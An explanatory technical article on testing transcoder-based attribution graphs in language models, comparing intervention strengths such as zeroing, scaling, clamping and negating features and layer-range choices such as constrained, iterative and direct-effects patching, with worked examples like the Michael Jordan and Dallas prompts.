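# How intervention strength and layer choice affect tests of transcoder circuits in language models

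## Transcoder features, attribution graphs and why they need testing

A transcoder circuit is a proposed explanation of how a language model reached a particular output. It is a graph of small internal units, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise, with arrows showing how one unit affects another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, obtain these graphs by training a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the language model. Because the graph comes from the imitation, they test it by changing one of the units in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. The result can depend on both how strongly they change the unit and which layers they change it in.

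### The model underneath

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. The stream starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer reads it and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a set of weights called the attention pattern determines how much each position draws from each earlier one. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalization step divides it by a measure of its size. At the end, the model turns the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A further function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

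Researchers generally consider individual neurons in an MLP layer poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder replaces them with a much larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active on any token. Researchers give a feature a label, such as "Michael Jordan" or "say a sport", by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

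### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

The simpler design is the per-layer transcoder (PLT), which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied to circuit analysis. Each MLP layer gets its own PLT, which receives the same input as the MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, built its attribution graphs on CLTs. It studied two models, a small 18-layer research model (18L) and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

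Two formulas define a CLT. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activations of the features that read there are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ holds one direction per feature, and multiplying the stream by it gives each feature's pre-activation, which measures how strongly the stream points along that feature's direction. JumpReLU, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) defines it, then leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero if it is below, with a separate learned threshold for each feature. If the threshold is 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.4 gives 0 and one of 0.6 gives 0.6, so the output jumps from 0 to about 0.5 when the pre-activation crosses the threshold.

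The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Each column of a decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is a decoder vector, the direction that one feature adds to one layer's output. A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. 18L has no MLP in layer 0, so its CLT has 17 layers. A feature in layer 1 therefore has 17 decoder vectors, and a feature in the last layer has one. For a PLT the sum has a single term, $\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell}$. Many implementations also add constant bias terms to the encoder and the decoder.

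Training balances a small gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, summed over layers, against a small number of active features. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on 18L had 10 million features, averaged 88 active features per token, and had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their 30-million-feature CLT for Haiku averaged 235 active features per token and had an error of 21.7%.

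The argument for the cross-layer design is that the same features recur across a model's layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapses this path into features at layer 1. PLTs are still widely used. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used them in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and note that CLTs take more compute to train and more memory to run.

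### From a transcoder to a graph

Running a model with a CLT's estimates in place of every MLP output gives a replacement model, which does not match the original very well. With the largest CLT, 18L's replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of cases, on a test set of prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors accumulate because those at one layer corrupt the input to the next.

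For a single prompt, though, researchers can repair the match. They run the underlying model (the original one) on the prompt, record what happens, and build a local replacement model as follows:

1. They substitute the CLT for the MLP layers.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization divisors at the values recorded on that prompt.
3. At each token position and layer they add back an error term, equal to the real MLP output minus the CLT's estimate.

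The local replacement model now reproduces the underlying model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. The steps between one feature's activation and the next feature's pre-activation are also linear, because freezing holds the attention weights and normalization denominators constant, and the features have replaced the nonlinear MLPs.

This makes it possible to give each direct effect an exact number. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

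$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that stays fixed for the prompt. The weight comes from following every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder direction, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention layers:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

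Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the source and target features read the residual stream, and $J_{\ell}$ is the matrix that maps a change in the stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$ to the resulting change at the target's position and layer, with MLP outputs held fixed. Because one edge of a CLT graph sums the effects of what the source writes at several layers, an experimenter who alters the source at only one layer tests only part of the edge.

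A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, plus its bias if it has one:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} + b_t$$

Suppose a source has activation 4 and its weight to the target is 0.5, so the edge is 2. If two other sources contribute 1.5 and −0.5 and there is no bias, the target's pre-activation is 3. This is above the target's threshold of 1.2, so its activation is also 3. Without the first source, the pre-activation would be 1, which is below the threshold. The target would then switch off, even though that source accounts for only two-thirds of its input in the graph.

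An attribution graph collects all these edges for one prompt. It starts from the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and the error terms, passes through the active features at each position, and ends at the logits of the most likely next tokens (enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten). Each edge represents only a direct effect. An effect that reaches its target through another feature, called a knock-on effect, appears as a path of several edges. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With the default settings in *Circuit Tracing*, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

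### An example: Michael Jordan and basketball

Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model put a probability of 65.3% on "basketball", 6.6% on "golf" and 2.1% on "football". (The same prompt has become something of a standard: Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, use it to demonstrate their open-source library for making such graphs.)

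Many features in the graph have nearly the same role on this prompt, so the researchers grouped them by hand into supernodes. The simplified graph has two main routes. On one, the words "plays" and "sport" activate "sport" features and "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports alike. On the other, a supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activates a "basketball discussion" supernode, which raises the basketball logit and lowers the football logit. The Michael Jordan supernode also has a direct edge to the basketball logit.

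A supernode is a judgement about what matters on one prompt, and its members can be untidy. One feature in the Michael Jordan group is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The detailed graph also lists the inputs to one late "discussing basketball" feature, a few of which are these:

| Input | Layer | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Another "discussing basketball" feature | 7 | +0.201 |
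| "Michael Jordan and other famous Michaels" | 4 | +0.055 |
| "sport" | 1 | +0.040 |
| Error node at "of" | 10 | +0.020 |
| Error node at "of" | 12 | −0.039 |
| "on/in/as" | 1 | −0.043 |

The absolute strengths in the full list add up to almost exactly 1, so they are best read as shares of the feature's total input. Most of the list makes sense, but this feature's own direct edge to the basketball logit is slightly negative (−0.012), although the supernode it belongs to has a positive one. Its edges to hockey and football are more negative (−0.041 and −0.045). Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the feature may well make basketball more likely by lowering the hockey and football logits more than the basketball logit.

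The error nodes in the table are the error terms from the local replacement model. Each represents the part of one MLP output that the CLT failed to reconstruct. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they can't be traced back further, and they have no label. For this feature they supply about 14% of the input, little enough that the explanation is still readable. In other graphs, they obscure the explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find the origin of the refusal.

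### Why a graph is a hypothesis

The error terms force the local replacement model to match the underlying model exactly, so the match is no evidence about mechanism. A badly trained transcoder would match just as well, only with larger error terms. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Two systems can reach the same answer on a prompt through different steps, and they will then react differently when someone disturbs a step.

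CLTs have a particular weakness that comes from the same property that makes their graphs short. In the Copenhagen example, the PLT graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforcing each other across layers, while the CLT graph shows none of this. If the underlying model does work this way, the CLT graph has the causal structure wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes Boolean logic, where the true circuit is known. The CLT represented a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits while still matching the model's behaviour. An earlier write-up of the same work, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, attributes this to the pressure for few active features. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language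 models that PLTs and CLTs sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour, in which case at least one of the two graphs must be misleading about the steps.

Arithmetic gives a similar reason to doubt attribution graphs. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations cites evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition show "lookup table" features, each covering particular combinations of inputs, but no helix. The review treats the graphs as a source of hypotheses about circuits, which researchers then have to test with interventions.

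Because attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, they also omit why the model attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation. An intervention that also holds attention fixed will not reveal this omission.

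What interventions can check is whether the underlying model responds to a disturbance as the graph implies. The degree to which it does is called mechanistic faithfulness, and it varies with the size of the disturbance and the distance from it. The basic test is simple to state. An experimenter runs the underlying model on the prompt, reads off a feature's activation $a$, and picks a new value $a'$. The experimenter then adds the difference to the real MLP output during a second run:

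$$\Delta = (a' - a)\, d$$

where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen do this with PLTs, where there is one MLP output to edit. Adding only the difference leaves the rest of that output in place, including whatever the transcoder failed to capture. A CLT feature has many decoder vectors, so the experimenter must also choose a range of layers, and Ameisen and colleagues mostly do so by constrained patching, which fixes the MLP outputs within the range in advance. Beyond the edited layers the model's own MLPs do the computing. The experimenter reads the later features and the logits and compares them with the graph.

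In the Michael Jordan example, the graph implies that the "sport" route and the Michael Jordan route run in parallel, so disrupting either should lower the basketball logit but have little effect on the other route. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations in each supernode in turn, the logit changed a great deal and the other supernode changed much less. If suppressing "sport" had also eliminated the Michael Jordan features, that would have been evidence against two parallel routes.

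## Zeroing, clamping, scaling and negating a feature

Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the Michael Jordan features, but they could also have set them to zero, halved them or multiplied them by −5. They could have made any of these changes in one layer or in ten. The new value and the range of layers are separate choices. The value determines how much of a feature's decoder vectors to add or subtract, and the range determines which of those vectors to use.

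Experimenters usually describe the new value by a multiplier $M$, so that $a' = Ma$. The change they inject at layer $\ell$ is then

$$\Delta^{\ell} = (a' - a)\, d^{\ell} = (M - 1)\, a\, d^{\ell}$$

where $d^{\ell}$ is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. A CLT feature has one such change for every layer in the chosen range, all with the same factor $(M-1)a$. For a supernode, the experimenter adds up the changes of its members.

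The formula has $M-1$ rather than $M$ because the MLP output already contains the feature's contribution once. Call that contribution, $a\,d^{\ell}$, one unit. For a feature with an activation of 4, the common multipliers work out as follows:

| Multiplier | New activation | Injected change | In units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | $+4d^{\ell}$ | adds one |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | no change |
| 0 | 0 | $-4d^{\ell}$ | removes one |
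| −1 | −4 | $-8d^{\ell}$ | removes two |
| −2 | −8 | $-12d^{\ell}$ | removes three |
| −4 | −16 | $-20d^{\ell}$ | removes five |
| −5 | −20 | $-24d^{\ell}$ | removes six |

Negating a feature is twice as large an intervention as zeroing it. Changing the multiplier $M$ from −2 to −4 doubles it but increases the injected change only from three units to five. Since $M = -4$ subtracts five units, the equal and opposite intervention is $M = 6$, which adds five, not $M = 4$.

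Even $M = 0$ removes only one feature's contribution. Related features stay in, and so does the reconstruction error.

### Scaling against clamping

Scaling multiplies each feature's activation on the prompt, so it preserves the proportions within a supernode. Suppose one member has an activation of 8 and another has 2. Scaling with $M = -1$ adds −16 and −4 times their decoder vectors, which keeps the four-to-one ratio. Clamping both to −5 gives changes of −13 and −7, so the weaker feature has much more relative weight than it had in the graph.

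A clamped value is also hard to compare between features, because activations have no natural unit. Doubling a feature's encoder direction and threshold doubles its activations, and if its decoder vectors are also halved, the transcoder's outputs don't change. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used in training doesn't change either, since it depends on the product of the activation and the size of the decoder vectors. A multiplier of −2 has the same effect before and after this rescaling, but a feature clamped to 5 contributes half as much afterward.

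Clamping is useful for holding a feature at the same level on several prompts, whatever the model would have computed. The size of the injected change then depends on the feature's original activation on each prompt. Scaling by a fixed factor is guaranteed to match clamping to a fixed value only when the factor and the value are both zero.

The circuit-tracer library sets a feature to an absolute value. Hanna and colleagues specify an intervention as a layer, a token position, a feature index and the new value. In their example on the Michael Jordan prompt, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 of layer 8, at position 3, to 5.0. The library returns the new logits and feature activations. The layer only identifies the feature, and the patching method, which is chosen separately, determines how far the edit reaches through the later layers.

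To scale a feature, a user has to multiply its original activation by the chosen factor and pass the result as the new value. The library can report the original activations, so a user can negate a feature whose activation is 3.2 by passing −3.2. Readers also need the original activation to know whether a new value of 5.0 strengthened or weakened the feature.

### Features that are off on the prompt

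If $a = 0$, the injected change is zero for every $M$, so scaling can't activate an inactive feature, and zeroing or negating one has no effect.

Zeroing a feature that is already inactive has no effect, which can distort an evaluation. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs the same activations it reads. They ranked its features by importance for sentiment, both sentence by sentence and averaged over many sentences, and compared each ranking with the effect of zeroing the features in the small language model GPT-2. The sentence-by-sentence ranking had a mean correlation of 0.41 with these effects, against −0.27 for the averaged ranking, which used a linear classifier. But many features near the top of the averaged ranking were inactive in any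 given sentence, so zeroing them had no effect. Among active features only, the sentence-by-sentence ranking lost its advantage, with a correlation of 0.20 against 0.29.

A feature can matter because it is inactive. In Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features, which is part of why the model answers at all. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Scaling can't test their role on the Michael Jordan prompt, because their activations there are zero and stay zero when multiplied. An experimenter has to set them to a positive value instead, and an obvious choice is their value on the Michael Batkin prompt.

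In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) swapped features in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku answers with "Austin". The graph for this question has an intermediate group of Texas features. They found the corresponding California features by running the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

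For a borrowed value the formula changes slightly. The original activation is zero, so if the experimenter uses $k$ times the activation $a_{\text{ref}}$ from the other prompt, the injected change is

$$\Delta^{\ell} = k\, a_{\text{ref}}\, d^{\ell}$$

There is no existing contribution to subtract. "Six times" therefore adds six units to an inactive feature and only five to an active one.

Hanna and colleagues reproduced the Dallas experiment in Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4, which lowered them by five times their original value, and set the California features to "10 times their original value". If the California features were off on the Dallas prompt, as one would expect, the original value must come from the Oakland prompt, since ten times zero is zero. The California features would then have risen from zero to ten times their Oakland value.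 The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely next word at 30.3%.

Values borrowed from another prompt often need to be scaled up in this way. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", they set the synonym features to six times their activation on a synonym prompt, which they call an unnatural strength. The intervention began to work at about four times that activation. Scaling a value taken from real text can therefore push it well outside the range that real text produces.

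Values can also come from the feature's usual range. Xie and Al-Moubayed added a constant to the activation instead of multiplying it, which works whether or not the feature is active. To choose the constant, they tried 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the median activation of a few important features on text where those features were active. They kept the smallest value that shifted the predicted probability of positive sentiment by at least 0.02 on average without pushing too many predictions close to 0 or 1. They also adjusted the constant for each feature, because some features normally have much larger activations than others.

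### Values below zero

Transcoder activations are never negative, so a feature is either off or positive. This holds for JumpReLU and for two common alternatives: ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero, and TopK, which keeps only the largest few. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found all three to be reasonable choices for open transcoders.

A feature's activation is zero on almost every token, but multiplying an active feature by a negative number gives it a value that no input could produce. This is possible because the experimenter edits the activation after the activation function has been applied. The circuit-tracer package description, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, refers to setting features "to arbitrary values".

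A transcoder cannot produce negative feature activations, but the underlying model has no feature activations, only vectors, and its MLP outputs can point partly against a decoder vector for many reasons. Setting a feature to a small negative value may leave the model in a fairly ordinary state, while a large negative value can take it off-distribution and produce effects unrelated to the circuit.

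Negating a feature represents the opposite concept only if the model uses the reversed direction for that concept, and there is some evidence that it often doesn't. The antonym and synonym features in Haiku have opposite functions, but every antonym feature's encoder direction has a positive inner product with every synonym feature's, so they point partly the same way. Among the decoder vectors, even the most opposed pair has an inner product only slightly below zero. Negating an antonym feature is therefore not equivalent to adding a synonym feature, and Lindsey and colleagues injected the synonym features separately.

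Many features, such as those for Texas or Spanish, have no opposite. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, steered negatively on the Texas features in the Dallas example using Neuronpedia, a website where users can explore features and graphs and steer supernodes directly. The model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Hanna and colleagues multiplied a group of Spanish features by −2 while Gemma-2 continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and the model switched to English. These outputs look more like the model's next-best options once the original signal has gone than like opposites.

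An arithmetic example shows the risk of reading too much into the particular output. Haiku normally answers 95 when asked for 36+59. When Ameisen and colleagues negated the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, and when they negated the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the first answer, since 9+9 ends in 8, but not the second, since 6+6 ends in 2.

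A more literal reading of negation is over-subtraction. Subtracting the feature's contribution once removes it, and subtracting any more pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. In the graph, the multiplier applies to each of the feature's outgoing edges, so the edges vanish at 0 and change sign at −1. For example, the "basketball discussion" features lower the football logit. Zeroing them ends that suppression, while negating them should promote football by the same amount.

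Over-subtraction can also make a minor contributor look necessary. For example, a target feature might have a threshold of 1.2 and a pre-activation of 3, of which the source being tested contributes 1. Zeroing the source lowers the pre-activation to 2, so the target weakens but stays on. Negating the source lowers it to 1, which switches the target off.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the experimenter means to remove. If the chosen features carry only half of a signal, and the rest is in features left out of the supernode or in the reconstruction error, then $M = -1$ subtracts about as much as the whole signal. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their experiments need negative values because the chosen features are incomplete in this way. But the injected vector is the same whether it compensates for missing features or overshoots, so a changed output under $M = -1$ does not show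 which happened.

### Ablation, inhibition and strength

Papers use the terms for these interventions inconsistently. Strictly, ablating a feature means setting it to zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed use the word this way. Ameisen and colleagues do too when they explain why they steer negatively "instead of ablating", but they also write of "ablating" the sport and Michael Jordan supernodes, whose activations they negated. Hanna and colleagues describe features as "ablated" at multipliers of −4 and −2, and write that they "simply turn them off" at −2. Lindsey and colleagues define inhibiting a feature as clamping it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is scaling, since the value depends on the prompt.

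The word "strength" can also cause confusion. Ameisen and colleagues studied how 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They label one set of results with both an "inhibition factor of 1" and a "strength of −1". Elsewhere they describe negating the same supernodes as steering with a factor of −1, so the multiplier here is almost certainly −1. But a reader could reasonably take an inhibition factor of 1 to mean removing one unit, which would be zeroing.

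| Wording | Source | Multiplier | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ablation" | Xie and Al-Moubayed | 0 | 1 |
| "Ablating" the sport features | Ameisen and colleagues | −1 | 2 |
| "Inhibition factor of 1" | Ameisen and colleagues | −1 | 2 |
| Spanish features "ablated" | Hanna and colleagues | −2 | 3 |
| Texas features "ablated" | Hanna and colleagues | −4 | 5 |
| "Strength" of −5 | Ameisen and colleagues | −5 | 6 |

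So two papers can both report an ablation even though one made a change five times as large as the other, relative to the feature's contribution. The simplest fix is to report each feature's original and new activation, so that readers can calculate the relative size of the change.

### Adding a steering vector instead

In activation steering, an experimenter adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream, with a coefficient $\beta$ that they are free to choose:

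$$x \leftarrow x + \beta v$$

In the standard transformer design, an MLP layer adds its output to the stream, so editing a PLT feature is a special case of steering, with $v = d$ and $\beta = (M-1)a$. It differs from other steering in that the transcoder determines the direction, while the prompt and the multiplier together determine the amount. A CLT feature can't be edited with a single vector because it writes a different vector to each layer. Adding each of these vectors during the forward pass risks counting the same effect twice.

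The edit can test a graph because it is linked to the prompt. If the experimenter multiplies feature $s$ by $M$, the graph implies a direct change of $(M-1)A_{s \to t}$ in the pre-activation of each target $t$. A free vector corresponds to no node, so the graph has no edge to compare with the result. The experimenter can still add the same vector to the local replacement model and the underlying model and compare their responses. Ameisen and colleagues did this with random directions and with features' encoder directions, and compared both with edits to an earlier feature's activation. They believe the feature edits stay closest to the model's normal states. Random directions may fall where the model is relatively inactive, and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder directions.

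Adding a feature's encoder direction to the residual stream imitates the input that would activate the feature, whereas editing the feature's activation leaves its inputs alone and changes only its output.

Setting a borrowed feature to ten times its reference value is close to free steering, because the experimenter has tuned the strength, although the transcoder still supplies the direction. When Gemma-2 answers "Sacramento", the later layers have evidently used a strong California signal to choose a capital. This result is weaker evidence that a Texas signal, at its original strength on the prompt, led the model to "Austin".

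## Choosing the layers: constrained patching and its alternatives

Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, the experimenter has to decide which of its decoder vectors to use and whether the outputs of the MLP layers in between may change in response. The most obvious procedure, adding every vector as the forward pass reaches its layer, can count the same effect twice, as Ameisen and colleagues warn.

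### Double counting

Suppose a feature reads at layer 2 and, according to the CLT, adds 1 to the MLP outputs of both layer 2 and layer 3. If an experimenter doubles the feature's activation, each output should rise by 1. But the CLT has only learned to reproduce the MLP outputs, so its decoder vectors don't show why layer 3's output contained that 1. The layer 3 MLP may have produced it in response to layer 2's output. If so, when the experimenter adds 1 at layer 2, the layer 3 MLP's output also rises by 1. The experimenter then adds the feature's decoder vector for layer 3, so the total change there is 2 instead of the expected 1.

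If layer 4 also passes on whatever layer 3 added, and the feature writes 1 there too, the change at layer 4 is 3. The excess grows with every layer. The same error affects removal. Zeroing the feature should subtract 1 at each layer, but this procedure subtracts 2 at layer 3, which is the correct change for $M = -1$, and 3 at layer 4, which is the correct change for $M = -2$. The experimenter would report an ablation, although the later layers had received negative multiples of the feature.

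It is also possible that the two writes are independent. Both MLPs may respond to the same earlier signal, in which case layer 3 would have written its 1 whatever happened at layer 2. Adding both decoder vectors is then correct, and an experimenter who edits only layer 2 to be safe gets no change at layer 3 at all. The decoder vectors look the same in both cases. These are the changes at layers 2 and 3 when the correct answer is 1 and 1:

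| Procedure | Layer 3 responds to layer 2 | The writes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Add both vectors during the forward pass | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Edit layer 2 only | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Constrained patching of layers 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Constrained patching is right in both columns because it doesn't let the layer 3 MLP respond.

### Constrained patching

The procedure has five steps:

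1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and store the MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$, the attention patterns and the feature's activation $a$.
2. Choose a multiplier and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, compute an edited MLP output once, $\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a\,d^{\ell}$.
4. Put these edited outputs in place of whatever the MLPs in the range would now compute.
5. Resume the ordinary forward pass after the range, and read the later features and the logits.

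Step 4 prevents double counting by replacing each MLP output inside the range with a value fixed in advance, so the only changes to those outputs are the intended ones. For a supernode, the edited output at a layer includes the contribution of every member that writes there. A member that reads at layer 8 has no decoder vector for layer 5, so it contributes only from layer 8 onward.

Attention layers inside the range still carry the edit from one position to another. Freezing an attention pattern fixes how much one position takes from another, but the information it takes can still change. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, describes a replacement model that uses the stored attention probabilities as fixed weights and recomputes the values they multiply from the current stream. If the values were not recomputed, an edit at the word "Dallas" could never reach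 the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

A drawback of constrained patching is that the experimenter must choose where the range ends. If it runs to the last layer, it fixes every MLP output from the feature onward, and the experiment no longer tests how the model responds. If it stops early, the intervention leaves out the feature's decoder vectors for later layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect.

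Constrained patching also makes feature activations measured inside the patched range hard to interpret. Suppose the source feature is in layer 1 and the range covers layers 1 to 5. The edit alters the residual stream that layer 3 reads, so a feature's activation there may change. An experimenter who records this will see a real change, but it has no effect inside the range because the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5 are already fixed. Layers from 6 onward then receive a stream that contains the source's edits but not layer 3's response to them.

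### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets later features in the patched range react to the edit, so features that were off in the original run may switch on. After editing the feature in layer 1, the experimenter uses the transcoder to recompute the features that read at layer 2, decodes their new values, recomputes the features at layer 3, and so on to the end of the range. The experimenter then passes the resulting residual stream back into the underlying model, which finishes the forward pass.

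Repeatedly encoding and decoding features through the layers captures more of what an intervention does, but it also lets errors build up. JumpReLU thresholds can make a small error much larger. Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 1.3 and a threshold of 1.2. If an error from the layer below lowers the pre-activation by 0.15, the feature switches off and its activation falls from 1.3 to 0. The input to each feature that depends on it is then wrong by 1.3 times the connecting weight, which may push some of those features across their own thresholds.

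A less visible problem with using iterative patching as a test is that the transcoder replaces the model's MLPs inside the range. Ameisen and colleagues note that the method accounts for all of an intervention's effects "at least according to the replacement model". The graph comes from the same transcoder, so effects that match it inside the range are weak evidence about the underlying model. A longer range leaves less of the computation to the underlying model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues recommend constrained patching for testing edges because it perturbs more precisely and limits indirect effects.

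The circuit-tracer library has the opposite default. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching standard, with constrained and direct-effects patching as options. In their Dallas experiment, they switched to a constrained intervention on layers 16 to 21 of Gemma-2, a range they explain is late enough for all the edited features to have an effect. This solves the problem of features that start writing at different layers, but any Texas feature that reads before layer 16 also writes before layer 16, and the intervention leaves those early contributions in place.

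### Single-layer and direct-effects patching

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses PLTs in its interventions. Each PLT feature writes to only one layer, so editing that layer covers everything the feature writes, and all the later MLPs can still respond to the edit.

With a CLT, the same procedure tests only part of an edge. Suppose writes at four layers contribute 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 to an edge of 2. Removing the first write lowers the target's pre-activation by 0.9, plus or minus the effect of any changes in the MLPs in between, so a drop of 1.1 doesn't refute an edge of 2. How much a single-layer edit misses depends on the feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the end of the model, and most fall in between.

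Direct-effects patching holds every other feature at its original value, so the edited feature can influence the output only through its direct edges. Hanna and Ameisen used it to rule out a simpler explanation of apparent planning in the Qwen-3 family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an", the article that fits "accountant". Its graph contains "accountant" features that activate "say a/an" features, which in turn raise the logit of "an". The simpler explanation would be that the decoder vector of an "accountant" feature happens to point in a direction that raises "an" directly. Combined with a general tendency to produce an article, this would produce "an" without any intermediate step.

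They first intervened with the other features free to respond. They set the planning features to zero on examples that a model got right, and to five times their usual activations on examples that it got wrong. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct article and multiplying raised it, in both cases mainly where the correct article was "an". When they repeated the interventions with the other features frozen, zeroing did less harm, and multiplying lowered performance as often as it improved it.

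So at least some of the effect must pass through other features instead of the direct route. The comparison doesn't show which ones, because the experimenters froze all of them at once. Based on the graph, the "say a/an" features are the likely candidates, and freezing only those would be a more specific test.

A constrained patch that extends to the last layer does much the same thing as direct-effects patching, since both stop every later MLP from responding. On its own, it provides little evidence about a circuit, but it can be compared with an intervention that allows knock-on effects. The difference between the two results measures those effects.

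| Method | What the experimenter holds fixed | What can respond | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained patching | Edited MLP outputs throughout the range | MLPs after the range | Knock-on effects that arise after the range |
| Iterative patching | The edited features | Transcoder features inside the range, MLPs after it | The spread of an effect, partly as the transcoder computes it |
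| Single-layer patching | The edited MLP output of one layer | All later MLPs | One of a CLT feature's writes, or all of a PLT feature's |
| Direct-effects patching | All other features | The output, through direct edges | How much of an effect needs no other feature |

With any of these methods, an experimenter can freeze the attention patterns or let them change. Ameisen and colleagues freeze them.

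### Moving the end of the range

Ameisen and colleagues examined how the end of the patching range matters using 18L's acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the "Analytics" features raise the DAG logit mostly indirectly, by activating groups labelled "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" in layer 13 and beyond. The researchers steered negatively on each Analytics feature with a large factor, always starting the range at layer 1 and varying where it ended.

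Based on the graph, they expected the effect on the logit to plateau before layer 13 and then shrink toward the final layer. When the range ends very early, the intervention includes only the feature's first few writes. Extending the range adds more of them, and the effect levels off once the remaining writes make little difference. From layer 13 onward, extending the range weakens the effect, because the "say" features would have written a weaker signal at each added layer, but the patch fixes that layer's output in advance. Once the range covers all of those layers, the suppression can no longer reach the logit through the "say" features, leaving only the direct effect.

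Suppose suppressing an Analytics feature can lower the logit by 3, of which 2.5 passes through the "say" features and 0.5 is direct. Patching a range that ends at layer 12 lowers the logit by about 3, while patching a range that ends at the last layer lowers it by 0.5. The results differ by a factor of six even though the feature, prompt and multiplier are the same. A researcher who tried only the longer range might conclude that the feature hardly mattered.

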